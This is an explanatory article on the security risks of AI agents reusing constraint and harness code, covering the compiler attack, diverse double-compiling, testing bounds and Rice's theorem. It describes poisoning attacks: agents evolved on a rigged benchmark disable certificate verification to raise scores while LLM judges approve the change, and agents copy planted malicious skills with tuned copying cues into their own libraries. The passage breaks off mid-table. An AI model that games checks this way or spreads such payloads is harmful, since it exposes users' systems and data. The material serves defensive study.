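# Security risks of reusing constraint code written by AI agents

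## How agents come to write and inherit constraint code

Constraint code is executable code that determines which actions an AI agent may take. Examples include a function that rejects illegal moves in a board game and a routine that stops an agent from overwriting a protected file. Human engineers used to write all constraint code. Language models now write it too, and several systems published in 2026 store it for other agents to reuse. Reuse saves work, but an agent that reuses a constraint also inherits its flaws. An attacker may have hidden an exception in the code, or the code may rely on an assumption that held only where it first ran or a lesson that its author learned from falsified data.

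There is little direct research on reused constraint code. Most of the evidence instead concerns written security rules and the tools and procedures that agents store for other purposes.

### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions through tools. It reads the state of its task, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. The model only produces text, so surrounding code, called the harness or scaffolding, sends it the prompt, extracts the action from its answer, runs the tool and returns the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) summarizes this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

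Developers also put an agent's limits in its harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists sandboxes, validators and permission boundaries as parts of the harness, along with tools and memory. It separates this infrastructure, which developers provide in advance, from code that agents create as they work and then keep or share, such as tests, temporary tools and reusable procedures. Constraint code traditionally belonged to the first group. Security teams, for example, write access rules as programs, a practice known as policy-as-code. The division is now less clear, because an agent can write the validator that a later agent must satisfy. Language models can also write safety policies, as in VeriGuard, where a model writes an agent's policy and a verifier checks it.

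### AutoHarness

Google DeepMind's *AutoHarness*, from March 2026, is the clearest example. In a chess competition for language models, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to write code that would catch such moves.

The language model writes two Python functions. The checker, `is_legal_action()`, takes the text of the game board and a proposed move, and returns True or False. `propose_action()` takes the board and returns a move. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), Carter Wendelken, one of the system's authors, explained that the checker is a partial model of the game. It predicts a single "validity bit", whereas a full model predicts the next position. The team deleted any list of available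 moves from the text of the board, because the code could have copied it. The language model therefore had to work out the rules from a description of the game and from its own mistakes.

In each round of learning, the current version of the code runs in ten parallel copies of the game for at most 1,000 steps, and a run stops at the first illegal move or crash. The system samples up to five failed steps, and a component called the critic consolidates the errors. The model then receives the old code with the errors and writes a new version. If `is_legal_action()` returned True for a move that the game rejected, the check was wrong, and the model revises both that function and `propose_action()`. If it returned False, the check was right, and only `propose_action()` needs revision.

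AutoHarness keeps all versions in a tree, with each rewrite attached to the version it came from, and scores each by its share of legal moves. It chooses which version to refine next using Thompson sampling, a method for dividing effort among options of uncertain value. The program draws a random number for every version, from a distribution that favours high scores and penalises versions it has already refined often, and refines the version with the highest draw. It will usually choose a version with 90% legal moves over one with 70%, but after several failed attempts to improve the better one, it chooses the weaker one. The search ends when a version reaches 100% or time runs out.

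Lou and colleagues describe three kinds of agent that can use the finished code:

- In the *action verifier*, the language model chooses a move and `is_legal_action()` checks it. If the function returns False, the harness asks the model again, with a warning that the move was illegal. Most of the experiments use this form.
- In the *action filter*, `propose_action()` generates a set of legal moves and the language model ranks them.
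- In the *policy*, code chooses every move, and play needs no language model at all.

A flaw in the code can affect the agent's behavior more in some of these roles than in others. A faulty verifier can let through a bad move only if the model proposed it. The model never sees the moves that a faulty filter leaves out, and nothing checks the moves that a faulty policy chooses.

The learned code reached 100% legal moves on fresh test runs in all 145 games the team took from TextArena, a collection of text games. The team left out nine games whose moves consist of free-form language. For the 32 games later used in matches, the search took 14.5 iterations on average, with 19 games taking fewer than ten and chess taking 64. Across 16 two-player games, with 40 matches in each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its harness won 56.3% of matches against the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In 16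 one-player games, the harness raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. Policies written entirely in code averaged 0.870, slightly ahead of the 0.844 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned with high reasoning effort. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the method doesn't depend on them.

A constraint can fail in two ways: a false permit allows an action that it should forbid, and a false refusal forbids an action that it should allow. The 100% figure in AutoHarness is the share of moves that turned out legal, so it covers only false permits. In matches, legality fell slightly short of 100% in some games. AutoHarness gives no rate for legal moves that the checker wrongly refused, and its rules for revising the code do not cover that mistake. A false refusal hardly matters for a game-playing agent, which can usually find another move, but it could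 be serious if a checker blocks a hospital's urgent order.

Every harness in these experiments was built for one game, and even variants of the same game had separate harnesses. The harness for the standard version of the board game Breakthrough needed two learning steps, while the one for the small-board version needed 136. Each checker was therefore used only in the setting where it had been corrected. Lou and colleagues hope to build "a library of reusable harnesses". Agents would then use checkers they did not write, in settings where those checkers had not been tested.

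### How the code travels

Such libraries now exist. Agents also get code from other agents by copying it into a repository, installing it from a public registry, or receiving it from an earlier version of themselves.

The simplest way for an agent to inherit constraint code is to copy it. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for better harnesses, in which a coding agent can consult a collection of ready-made components. Some of these are constraint code, or close to it: checks that the arguments of a tool call have the right form, and a rough classifier of what a tool's effects will be. The instructions tell the agent to copy whatever it adopts into the new harness, together with its dependencies, rather than load it from the collection at run time. The new harness therefore doesn't depend on the collection, but later corrections to the original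 won't reach the copies unless someone goes looking for them.

Agents also imitate the code around them. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents in four open-source repositories. When handling errors in new code, the agents followed the pattern of nearby code in all 945 working implementations that the study could classify. They did the same for the format of a program's responses in 355 of 417 cases. An explicit rule in the repository's instruction file changed what they wrote. None of this code was constraint code, but if the habit extends to permission checks, agents will model new checks on weak ones already in the repository.

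Agents can also retrieve code from a shared library when they need it. A skill is a stored piece of code or instructions that an agent can retrieve and reuse, and a skill library is a collection of them. *Composing Task-specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes STITCH, a system with a library close to the one the AutoHarness team had in mind. In STITCH, a development agent studies failed runs, identifies a recurring cause and writes a component to address it. Each accepted component enters the library with a description of when to use it and a contract that lists its inputs, outputs and dependencies. For a new task, a language model reads the descriptions and selects components, and a compiler connects them.

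One of these components, State Guard, is constraint code in the full sense. It arose because agents kept destroying files that they needed later. In one task, an agent opened a damaged database and erased the log it needed to repair it. State Guard saves the protected files before the agent's first action and blocks direct writes that it recognises. After every action it checks for indirect changes, and if it finds any, it restores the files and reports the action to the agent as failed. On a sample of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, a GPT-5.6 model succeeded in 60.0% of attempts without State Guard, 66.7% with it switched on for every task, and 72.2% with STITCH choosing among all the components.

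An admission gate is a check that new code must pass before other agents can retrieve it. The gate in STITCH tests whether a component activates as intended and whether it raises task success. A component with a hidden exception could pass both tests if nothing triggered the exception while they ran.

The incentive to reuse is strong. Kuang and colleagues estimate that selecting and connecting components takes 2.7% of the resources used in one attempt at a Terminal-Bench task, while writing a new harness would take at least as much as 17 attempts. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) reports that learned harness code cut calls to the language model by 76.0 to 91.8%. On a set of web-browsing tasks, the success rate with this code stayed at about 45% across three models, while an ordinary tool-calling agent's rate fell from 30.0% with a large model to 6.7% with a small one. In *Learning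 Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026), procedures worked out by Gemini 2.5 Flash and reused unchanged raised the accuracy of a later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by 10.7 to 32.8 percentage points on five tasks. These last two studies concern general-purpose code rather than constraints, but they show that later models can use code stored by earlier ones. They also suggest that the weakest models gain most from inherited code, and those models are presumably the least able to spot a flaw in it.

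A public registry is a site that, unlike a team's own library, lets outsiders publish software packages or skills for others to install. An installed package may also bring in other packages, and an update may change it after someone has reviewed it.

Descent is the least visible route, since nobody has to fetch anything. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, give a formal account of agents that revise their own harness while the underlying model stays the same. In round *k*, the existing harness *H*ₖ₋₁ produces a batch of runs *B*ₖ, and an update procedure uses them to produce the next harness:

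*H*ₖ = Update(*H*ₖ₋₁, *B*ₖ)

If the procedure accepts no revision, *H*ₖ is the same as *H*ₖ₋₁. The next run loads *H*ₖ either way, so a flaw in one version persists until an update happens to remove it.

HarnessFlow derives new harness versions from earlier ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, its best harness was version 10, which descends from the original through versions 2, 4 and 8. The validation score rose from 67.60% to 79.20% along that line. To choose a parent, the system picks at random among the five best-scoring versions, with 65% of the weight on score and 35% on having few direct offspring. The score measures task success, so versions can also inherit code that doesn't contribute to it, such as a permission check that is never needed in the benchmark.

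Wei and colleagues warn that when companies share such revisions, one team's workaround can spread to teams with different permissions or data. Recovery then has to cover the faulty code and the skills, memories and caches derived from it. The routes also combine. An agent might install a skill from a registry, copy part of it into its harness and pass it on to ten later versions.

Four terms from software security describe the records that can accompany code when it is reused. Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. A digest is a short string computed from the artifact's contents, which in practice changes whenever the contents do. A signature is a value computed from an artifact with a secret key, which anyone with the matching public key can check. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as who built it or which tests it passed.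 HarnessFlow's tree, which stores each version's parent and edits, is a simple form of provenance.

### Backdoors, stale assumptions and poisoning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by an attacker. It takes very little to add one to a checker. For example, a function could correctly refuse every payment above a limit except when the payment reference contains a certain string. Ordinary tests will not contain the string, so the function passes them all. Anyone who can write to the library or registry could add a backdoor, including an employee or a thief with an employee's password. The agent that wrote the code could also have added it, either because it has hostile aims of its own or because of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads turn it against its user.

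A stale assumption is something the code takes for granted that was true where its author wrote it but is false where someone reuses it. For example, the Minesweeper code in *AutoHarness* assumes a board with ten mines. The cause is usually an ordinary change in a deployment, meaning one setting where an agent runs with its own tools, data, users and permissions. If a developer renames a tool or adds a new way to delete records, a guard that recognised every dangerous command last month can now miss one, although nobody has changed the guard. Wendelken said in his talk that the team had not modelled games whose rules change. Stale assumptions arise without an attacker, but attackers can find and exploit the gaps they leave.

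In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples or records from which an agent learns, and the agent then writes the harmful code itself. For example, suppose the game in AutoHarness falsely reported an illegal move as legal. Nothing in the loop would correct a checker that allowed the move, because the same false reports would be used both to write the checker and to score it, and the error would count as a success. Outside games, anyone whose words end up in an agent's records could do this, including a customer who files a support ticket, the owner of a web page, or an attacker who stages attacks in order to be studied. Staged attacks threaten learned security rules, which some systems derive from past attacks and give to agents in writing on later tasks. Poisoning is hard to detect from provenance records, because they will correctly list a trusted author.

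Reading the code is not always enough to tell which of these problems is present. For example, a network filter might block all outside addresses but one. The exception may be a backdoor, or it may be a test server that the company gave up last year and that anybody could now rent.

### Why a flawed constraint matters more than a flawed tool

When an ordinary tool misbehaves, the error can be caught elsewhere in the harness. A search tool that returns nonsense produces an answer that looks wrong, and a tool that tries to delete files has to pass any check that guards the file system. The constraint is that check, and other code relies on its result without checking again. In the action verifier, for example, the harness plays any move for which `is_legal_action()` returns True. If several tools depend on one checker, a single false permit exposes them all. The log also makes the action look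 safe, because it records that a check took place and the action passed. False refusals are much easier to notice, since work stops and people complain.

In AutoHarness, the game rejected illegal moves whatever the checker returned, a safeguard that most deployments lack. Wendelken called games friendly territory for the method because researchers have the true rules or can create them. A database has no such safeguard and will carry out a command to drop the customer table even if the command should not have been allowed.

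A fair objection to ranking constraints above tools is that a malicious tool runs with the agent's privileges and can steal data by itself, whereas a checker needs only to read a proposed action and return True or False. Developers can run such a checker without network access or permission to write files, which is a good reason to keep constraints narrow. Some constraints need more access, such as State Guard, which has to store and restore files. Isolation also doesn't prevent a checker from approving a harmful action, so a deployment needs a second limit that does not depend on the checker. Wei and colleagues recommend several, including minimal privileges, permissions that expire, and spending limits on consequential actions. For robots, they would keep emergency stops and limits on force and speed entirely outside the code that the agent can revise.

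## What theory says about trusting code written by another program

The problem of trusting code produced by another program predates language models and first arose with compilers, which translate readable source code into the binary files a computer runs. Most of the theory therefore concerns compilers or programs in general, and only part of it applies to constraint code.

### Thompson's compiler

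In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a three-stage backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. He had read about the idea in an Air Force security review of Multics, an earlier operating system.

The first is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. It usually stores its text as data and prints that text twice, once as data and once as code. Such a program can include any amount of extra code, which it copies along with the rest.

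The second stage works because a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source. The C compiler is written in C. Suppose a developer wants it to accept a new symbol, `\v`, for the vertical tab, which has character code 11. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses `\v`, so the developer first writes the number 11, compiles, and installs the result. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`. The source no longer contains the number 11, but each new compiler gets it from the binary of the compiler that built it.

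In the third stage, Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the source of the Unix `login` command and made the compiled version accept an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second addition that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions, using the self-copying trick. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both additions from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced a backdoored compiler, which produced a backdoored `login`. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

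The attack takes only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, got the original code from Thompson and ran it on an emulated 1970s Unix. After Cox rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source, the secret password still gave him full control of the machine. The backdoored compiler was 12,918 bytes and the clean one 10,724, but a victim would need a clean copy to notice the difference. Another group at Bell Labs installed Thompson's compiler in the 1970s. A bug made it grow as it recompiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the copying mechanism, though Thompson is not sure they ever realised what it was.

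### Diverse double-compiling

For decades defenders had no practical way to detect such a compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a method that uses a second compiler to check the first. The programmer Henry Spencer had sketched this method in a few sentences in 1998.

Let *A* be the binary of the suspect compiler, *s* the source code it supposedly came from, and *T* a second compiler that can compile *s*. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that results from compiling *s* with *X*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the check runs as follows:

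1. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *B*.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*.
3. Compare the result, c(*s*, *B*), with *A*, bit for bit.

*B* and *A* will normally be different files, because *T* translates differently. But if *s* is the source of *A*, *B* and *A* behave the same way, so they must produce the same output when they compile the same source: c(*s*, *B*) = c(*s*, *A*) = *A*. A backdoor hidden in *A* can't interfere, because *A* never runs in these three steps. If c(*s*, *B*) differs from *A*, either *A* contains something that *s* does not or one of the method's assumptions is false.

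The main assumption is that *T*, the computer it runs on and the tool that compares the files contain nothing that would affect this particular check. *T* can be slow, and even malicious in other ways. *T* must also interpret the language as *s* requires, and the compiler that *s* describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. To escape detection, an attacker has to subvert both compilers in a coordinated way, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

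A match proves only that source and binary correspond. If the source openly contains a backdoor, so does the binary, and the check passes. Wheeler's 2005 paper *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker adds malicious code to the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If version 2 compiles version 3, the backdoor can survive in version 3's binary, and a reviewer who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 will miss it.

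Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that the developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building an operating system from source, later used the method too. They obtained identical binaries on three operating systems. Wheeler considers this only limited reassurance, because the three systems shared many components.

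### What carries over to agents

A reviewer can check constraint code more directly than a compiler. If a checker is written in Python, the reviewer can read the same file that the agent's harness will run, with no separate binary to match to the source. Wheeler's method takes a good deal of work to establish that match for a compiler.

When an agent writes the next version of the checker, it acts as the compiler, and a reviewer of the new checker doesn't see the agent's instructions, tools or stored notes. If a developer deletes a bad line from the checker but leaves the instruction that produced it, the next version may contain the line again.

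Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tried a form of Thompson's attack on three research systems. In each, a coding agent takes a benchmark and then revises its own tools or instructions to score better. The attacker controls only the benchmark. In the most successful attack, five tasks asked for code that fetches data over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. The test servers used self-signed certificates, which a properly written program rejects, so the agents could pass only by switching off certificate verification. The researchers then gave the revised agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, involving public sites with valid certificates.

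The attack worked on two of the systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, without any changes to them. After all five poisoned runs, the evolved agents disabled verification in 30 of 30 solutions. Agents evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never disabled it. The third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a prompt that instructs its agent to avoid benchmark-specific changes, and the attack worked only after the researchers rewrote that prompt. Even then, it worked with only one of three models, Qwen3.5-397B.

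These agents were writing general-purpose code, but the result is relevant to constraints because certificate verification checks which servers a program may trust. The flaw was in an executable tool that produced code snippets in the Darwin Gödel Machine, while in the other two systems it was a written instruction.

As with the compiler, clean input did not remove the flaw. Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on clean HTTPS tasks. The three agents still disabled verification in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 solutions. A general security benchmark did little better, even with a certificate task added. Only a benchmark designed with knowledge of the attack had much effect, reducing the counts to 8, 0 and 0, and only the Hyperagents agent deleted the bad instruction. The flaw probably persists because it does not hurt performance on ordinary tasks,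 since a program that skips verification still fetches the page. How far such a flaw spreads depends on how many further copies each copy produces.

This attack differs from Thompson's in two ways. His compiler inserted the backdoor every time, whereas this attack depends on the model and the wording of its prompts. It also spreads familiar bad habits much more easily than secret backdoors. A benchmark meant to teach models a backdoor that released sensitive data on a keyword mostly failed, because the models treated it as a quirk of one data source. If this difference holds for constraints, an agent that rewrites a checker is more likely to pass on a lax check than a secret password.

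The flaw was also easy to see, but review did not remove it. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a committee of three language-model judges that reviews every change. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed disabling verification everywhere because it raised the score. In a run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, the agent called the change a "security anti-pattern" and proposed to undo it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction to disable verification stayed.

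Wheeler's defence does not directly apply to checkers written by language models. A model asked twice for the same checker will usually write two different programs, so a bit-for-bit comparison would fail even if neither had a flaw. A developer can still use a weaker version of the defence by having two models write the checker separately, running both on the same actions, and investigating any disagreement. This can expose only flaws that the two checkers do not share, and only if the actions tried trigger them.

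The same caution applies to using both checkers at once. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the limits for two controls that fail with probabilities *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ:

max(0, *p*ₐ + *p*ᵦ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*ₐ, *p*ᵦ)

If two checkers each wrongly allow one forbidden action in 1,000, and their errors are independent, about one forbidden action in a million will get past both. Without evidence that the errors are independent, the safe estimate is still one in 1,000. Two models trained on much the same public code may well make the same mistakes.

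### Defining the errors

Let *s* now stand for the state in which an agent acts and *a* for an action. L(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the action is truly permitted in that state and 0 if it is not. C(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the constraint allows the action and 0 if it refuses. In this notation, the two kinds of error are:

- a false permit, where C(*s*, *a*) = 1 and L(*s*, *a*) = 0
- a false refusal, where C(*s*, *a*) = 0 and L(*s*, *a*) = 1

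The rules of a game define L, but in a company L is what the people in charge would allow if they knew all the facts, and usually nobody has written all of it down. The constraint also has access to only part of the state. Suppose a payment is permitted only if a manager has approved it by phone, and the checker reads only the payment form. The same form can then arrive when L is 1 and when L is 0. No code can get both cases right, so whoever writes it has to decide which error is more acceptable.

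A backdoor, a stale assumption and a poisoned lesson each separate C from L in a different way. To plant a backdoor in a correct checker, the attacker picks a set *K* of triggers and writes

C(*s*, *a*) = 1 if (*s*, *a*) is in *K*, and L(*s*, *a*) otherwise.

The false permits are exactly the forbidden actions in *K*. An attacker who wants to disrupt work could make the code return 0 instead, for example to block every payment on a chosen day.

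When an assumption becomes stale, L changes but C stays the same. L₁ is the truth in the deployment where the code was written, and L₂ is the truth where someone reuses it. A checker that matches L₁ perfectly is wrong in the second deployment wherever L₁ and L₂ differ. For example, a rule that allows refunds of up to 10,000, written for a shop that trades in yen, is far too permissive in a shop that trades in dollars. A limit of 100 written for the dollar shop would block nearly every refund in the yen shop.

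In poisoning, the learner works only from labelled examples, not from L itself. Each label is supposed to equal L for that state and action. An attacker who alters the labels replaces L with a false standard, L′. A learner that fits the examples perfectly then produces C = L′, which is wrong wherever L′ differs from L. A score based on the same labels shows none of these errors.

The HTTPS benchmark is a subtler case because the attack needed no false labels. The attacker chose only examples from test servers where skipping verification was acceptable, and the agent generalised from them. A search of the agent's records for false entries would find none.

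### What a clean test can show

Suppose a checker makes no errors in *n* independent tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* notes that, by the exact formula, it takes 2,995 clean trials to put the rate below one in 1,000.

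With no failures in 10,000 tests, the bound on the error rate is about 3 in 10,000. In *AutoHarness*, Lou and colleagues tested each game's code on ten random seeds of 1,000 steps each, so this is the best bound their perfect scores could support. At that rate, an agent that takes a million actions could make about 300 errors. The 145 games total 1.45 million steps, but each game had its own checker, so the total doesn't tighten the bound for any one checker.

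Even 3 in 10,000 is too optimistic, because the steps in a run are not independent. Each position in a game depends on the one before, and a run that never reaches an endgame tests no endgame moves, however long it lasts. In the worst case, the steps within a run either all pass or all fail. The test then amounts to ten observations, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), a paper on setting cutoffs from clustered data, gives *n*²/Σ*m*ⱼ² as the worst-case effective number of observations for *n* observations in clusters of sizes *m*ⱼ. Here that is 10,000²/(10 × 1,000²) = 10. The right figure for a game lies between the two bounds, presumably near the lower one for short games that restart many times within a run.

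An upper bound on an event rate can change greatly depending on whether it is based on trials or distinct configurations. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) recorded no events in 141 trials in one condition of its experiment, and early drafts gave an upper bound of 2.65%. But the trials came from only nine distinct configurations, and counting those instead raises the bound to 29.9%.

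A backdoor defeats the bound even when every test is independent. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance once in a billion steps. The probability of meeting it at least once in 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000 ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000. A 95% chance of meeting it would take about three billion steps. The bound is still correct, since one in a billion is well below 3 in 10,000. But it describes the average over situations that the tester samples, and an attacker doesn't sample. If the trigger is a string of 12 random lowercase letters and digits in a payment reference, there are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and the attacker simply types the right one.

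Wheeler makes the same point about compilers, considering random testing "extremely unlikely" to find this kind of Trojan horse. But he notes that a narrow trigger is risky for the attacker, because an ordinary change to the program may stop it from ever firing. The attacker can reduce that risk by planting several triggers.

Testing is much more useful against outdated assumptions, provided the tests come from the new deployment. A bound obtained in the old deployment does not cover situations that never arose there.

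### Rice's theorem

Testing can miss a trigger, and no program can decide, for every checker, whether it ever allows a forbidden action. This follows from a result Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

No program can tell, for every possible checker, whether that checker ever allows a forbidden action. Suppose a program D could. For any program P, we can write a checker that runs P and allows everything once P finishes. If P runs forever, the checker never returns an answer and so allows nothing. The checker therefore allows a forbidden action exactly when P finishes, so D could be used to tell whether any program finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm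 can solve it.

This limit applies to methods that must give the right answer for every program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular checker is correct. An admission gate can also avoid the problem by rejecting any checker that it cannot prove safe, though this turns away some good ones. If the harness stops every checker after one second and restricts the length of its input, trying every input could settle the question in principle, but this is impractical because even a 100-byte input has about 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

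A more practical option is to write constraints in a restricted language. Suppose a rule may only compare a fixed set of fields with constants and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It has no loops, so it always finishes, and an algorithm can decide whether any request satisfies a given condition. A reviewer could use the algorithm to check whether the rules ever allow a payment above the limit. If the rules made an exception for a secret payment reference, the algorithm would return that reference as an example, so the reviewer wouldn't have to guess it. Such languages also make it much easier to prove properties of constraints.

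They don't remove the whole difficulty. Somebody still has to state what is forbidden, and if that statement is out of date, the algorithm will confirm that the rules match the outdated version. Ordinary code must also turn the agent's tool call into the fields that the rule compares, and Rice's theorem still applies to that code. For example, JavaScript's `parseInt` reads the text `1e6` as 1, while many other number parsers read it as a million. If the checking code uses `parseInt` and the bank uses one of the others, a rule with a limit of 100 would correctly approve a payment of 1, and the bank would send a million.

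## Experiments in which agents copy malicious code into their own libraries

Roesner and Kohno's attacker controlled the benchmark that agents used to revise themselves. But an attacker may only need to publish a few malicious skills where agents will read them, because agents that write new skills tend to imitate the ones they retrieve. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in August 2026 with an attack called EvoMal. They call the effect self-poisoning, because the agent itself writes, stores and runs the harmful code. Their experiments used executable tools for software engineering, not constraint code.

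### The attack

The target is a coding agent that builds its own skill library. For each task, the agent retrieves the skills whose descriptions best match it, reads their source code and writes a new skill. It then runs that skill and adds it to the library. The attacker can publish skills in the library but can't change the model, its instructions or the retrieval system, and can't make the agent run anything.

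Each planted skill looks like an ordinary helper, such as one that runs a project's tests. It also contains a payload (the harmful code) and a copying cue (elements that make the payload look like a standard part of any skill). In the main experiments, the payload stole fake credentials and could reach only a server on the same machine.

The team planted eight skills in a library with 232 harmless ones. From the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they used a keyword search fixed in advance to select 153 whose descriptions mentioned software tooling. They then asked an agent to write a reusable tool for each task. The agent saw the source code of the five best-matching skills but could not call them, so any harm had to come through a new skill that the agent wrote.

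### How often the agents copied the payload

Across six models, between 20.3% and 41.8% of tasks added a new malicious skill to the library, or 31 to 64 new skills per model. Including the eight that the attacker had planted, the library ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as it started with. Nearly all the copies worked when the agent ran them.

The rate is the product of two others, the share of tasks on which the agent retrieved a planted skill and the share of those on which it copied one. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model with the highest rate, this gives

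0.784 × 0.533 = 0.418

In tests of whole tasks, the agent retrieved a planted skill on 120 of 153 tasks and copied the malicious code on 64 of those 120. The retrieval rate was the same for every model because the retrieval system doesn't depend on the model. The copying rate ranged from 25.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 53.3% for DeepSeek. Larger models were not consistently safer, although Devstral-Small-2, with 22 billion parameters, copied the code more often than MiniMax-M2.7, which has about 230 billion.

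The copying cue made a large difference. When the team removed its three elements one after another, DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8% to 28.8%, then 22.2%, and finally 11.1% with the payload alone. In a control run where the eight skills had neither payload nor cue, DeepSeek reproduced their harmless helper code on 13.7% of tasks. It therefore copied the payload without the cue about as often as it copied harmless code.

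The attack did not depend much on the set-up. With only one planted skill among the 232 harmless ones, DeepSeek's rate was still 19.6%. Results were similar with two other coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, and with skills written in Bash or JavaScript instead of Python. The choice of tasks mattered more. Over all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. Within the original 153, it ranged from 84% on tasks from pytest, a testing tool, to zero on tasks from SymPy, an algebra package where the planted helpers were of little use.

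An attacker who knows roughly what an agent works on can exploit this. The team rewrote only the names and descriptions of the planted skills to match one family of tasks. The highest copying rate was then 86.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next on tasks involving a pytest feature. That figure comes from only 15 tasks, and on seven of them the model also copied the harmless versions. Across three task families with 85 tasks in total, the six models' rates ranged from 35.3% to 63.5%.

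### After the planted skills are withdrawn

A registry that discovers a malicious skill normally deletes it. To test whether deletion is enough, Wu and colleagues ran the agent for five further rounds. After each round, they replaced half of the library's other entries, mostly with skills the agent had just written. They left the planted skills in place in one version of the test and removed them after the initial round in the other.

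Withdrawing the planted skills did not lower Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate, which rose from 34.6% to 68%, slightly above the 66.7% it reached when the skills remained. The rate rose by about five percentage points to 29.4% for Google's Gemma-4-31B, stayed roughly level for Devstral, and fell by half for GPT-OSS. It dropped almost to zero straight away for DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The infection died out in DeepSeek, even though it had copied the planted skills more often than any other model, because the skills it wrote rarely matched later tasks. DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote skills that fitted one task closely and matched little else, while Qwen and Gemma tended to write general helpers, which matched many later tasks and so were retrieved again. DeepSeek and MiniMax each had 765 opportunities to retrieve an infected skill of their own, one for every task in five rounds, and neither ever did. The other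 four models did so between 287 and 741 times. When they retrieved these skills, they copied them at least as often as they had copied the attacker's. Qwen copied the malicious code 63% of the time from its own skills and 44% of the time from the planted ones.

Deleting the published skill therefore may not end the problem. The skills that the agent derived from it are much easier to find if each carries a provenance record, as *SkillJack* (2026) recommends.

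### A branching model of the spread

Epidemiologists use branching processes to study whether an infection spreads or dies out. Wu and colleagues applied one to the library. Each infected skill produces on average ρ new infected skills in the next round, where

ρ = *c* × *q* × φ

Here *c* is the probability that the agent copies the malicious code after retrieving the skill, *q* is the number of times it retrieves the skill per round, and φ is the fraction of new skills that survive in the library. If the library starts with *Z*₀ infected skills, the expected number after *t* rounds is *Z*₀ρ*ᵗ*, which shrinks if ρ is below 1 and grows if ρ is above 1.

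Two made-up cases illustrate the difference. Suppose the agent copies 40% of the time and half of its new skills survive. If it retrieves each infected skill three times per round, then

ρ = 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6

and ten infected skills dwindle to an expected 0.8 after five rounds. If the skills are more general and the agent retrieves each one six times, then

ρ = 0.4 × 6 × 0.5 = 1.2

and the same ten become about 25. The agent is no more willing to copy in the second case, but its copies reach more tasks.

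Chance also matters when there are few copies. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the line of a single infected skill with ρ = 1.2 has about a 69% chance of eventually dying out. With ten such skills, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 2%. Deleting nine of ten infected skills could therefore end the spread, but not reliably.

The model predicted the actual results poorly. The team estimated ρ for each language model from the first round of the test and compared it with the growth they later observed, measured as the average factor by which the rate changed per round.

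| Model | Predicted ρ | Observed growth per round | Final rate ÷ initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.145 | 1.97 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.983 | 0.92 |
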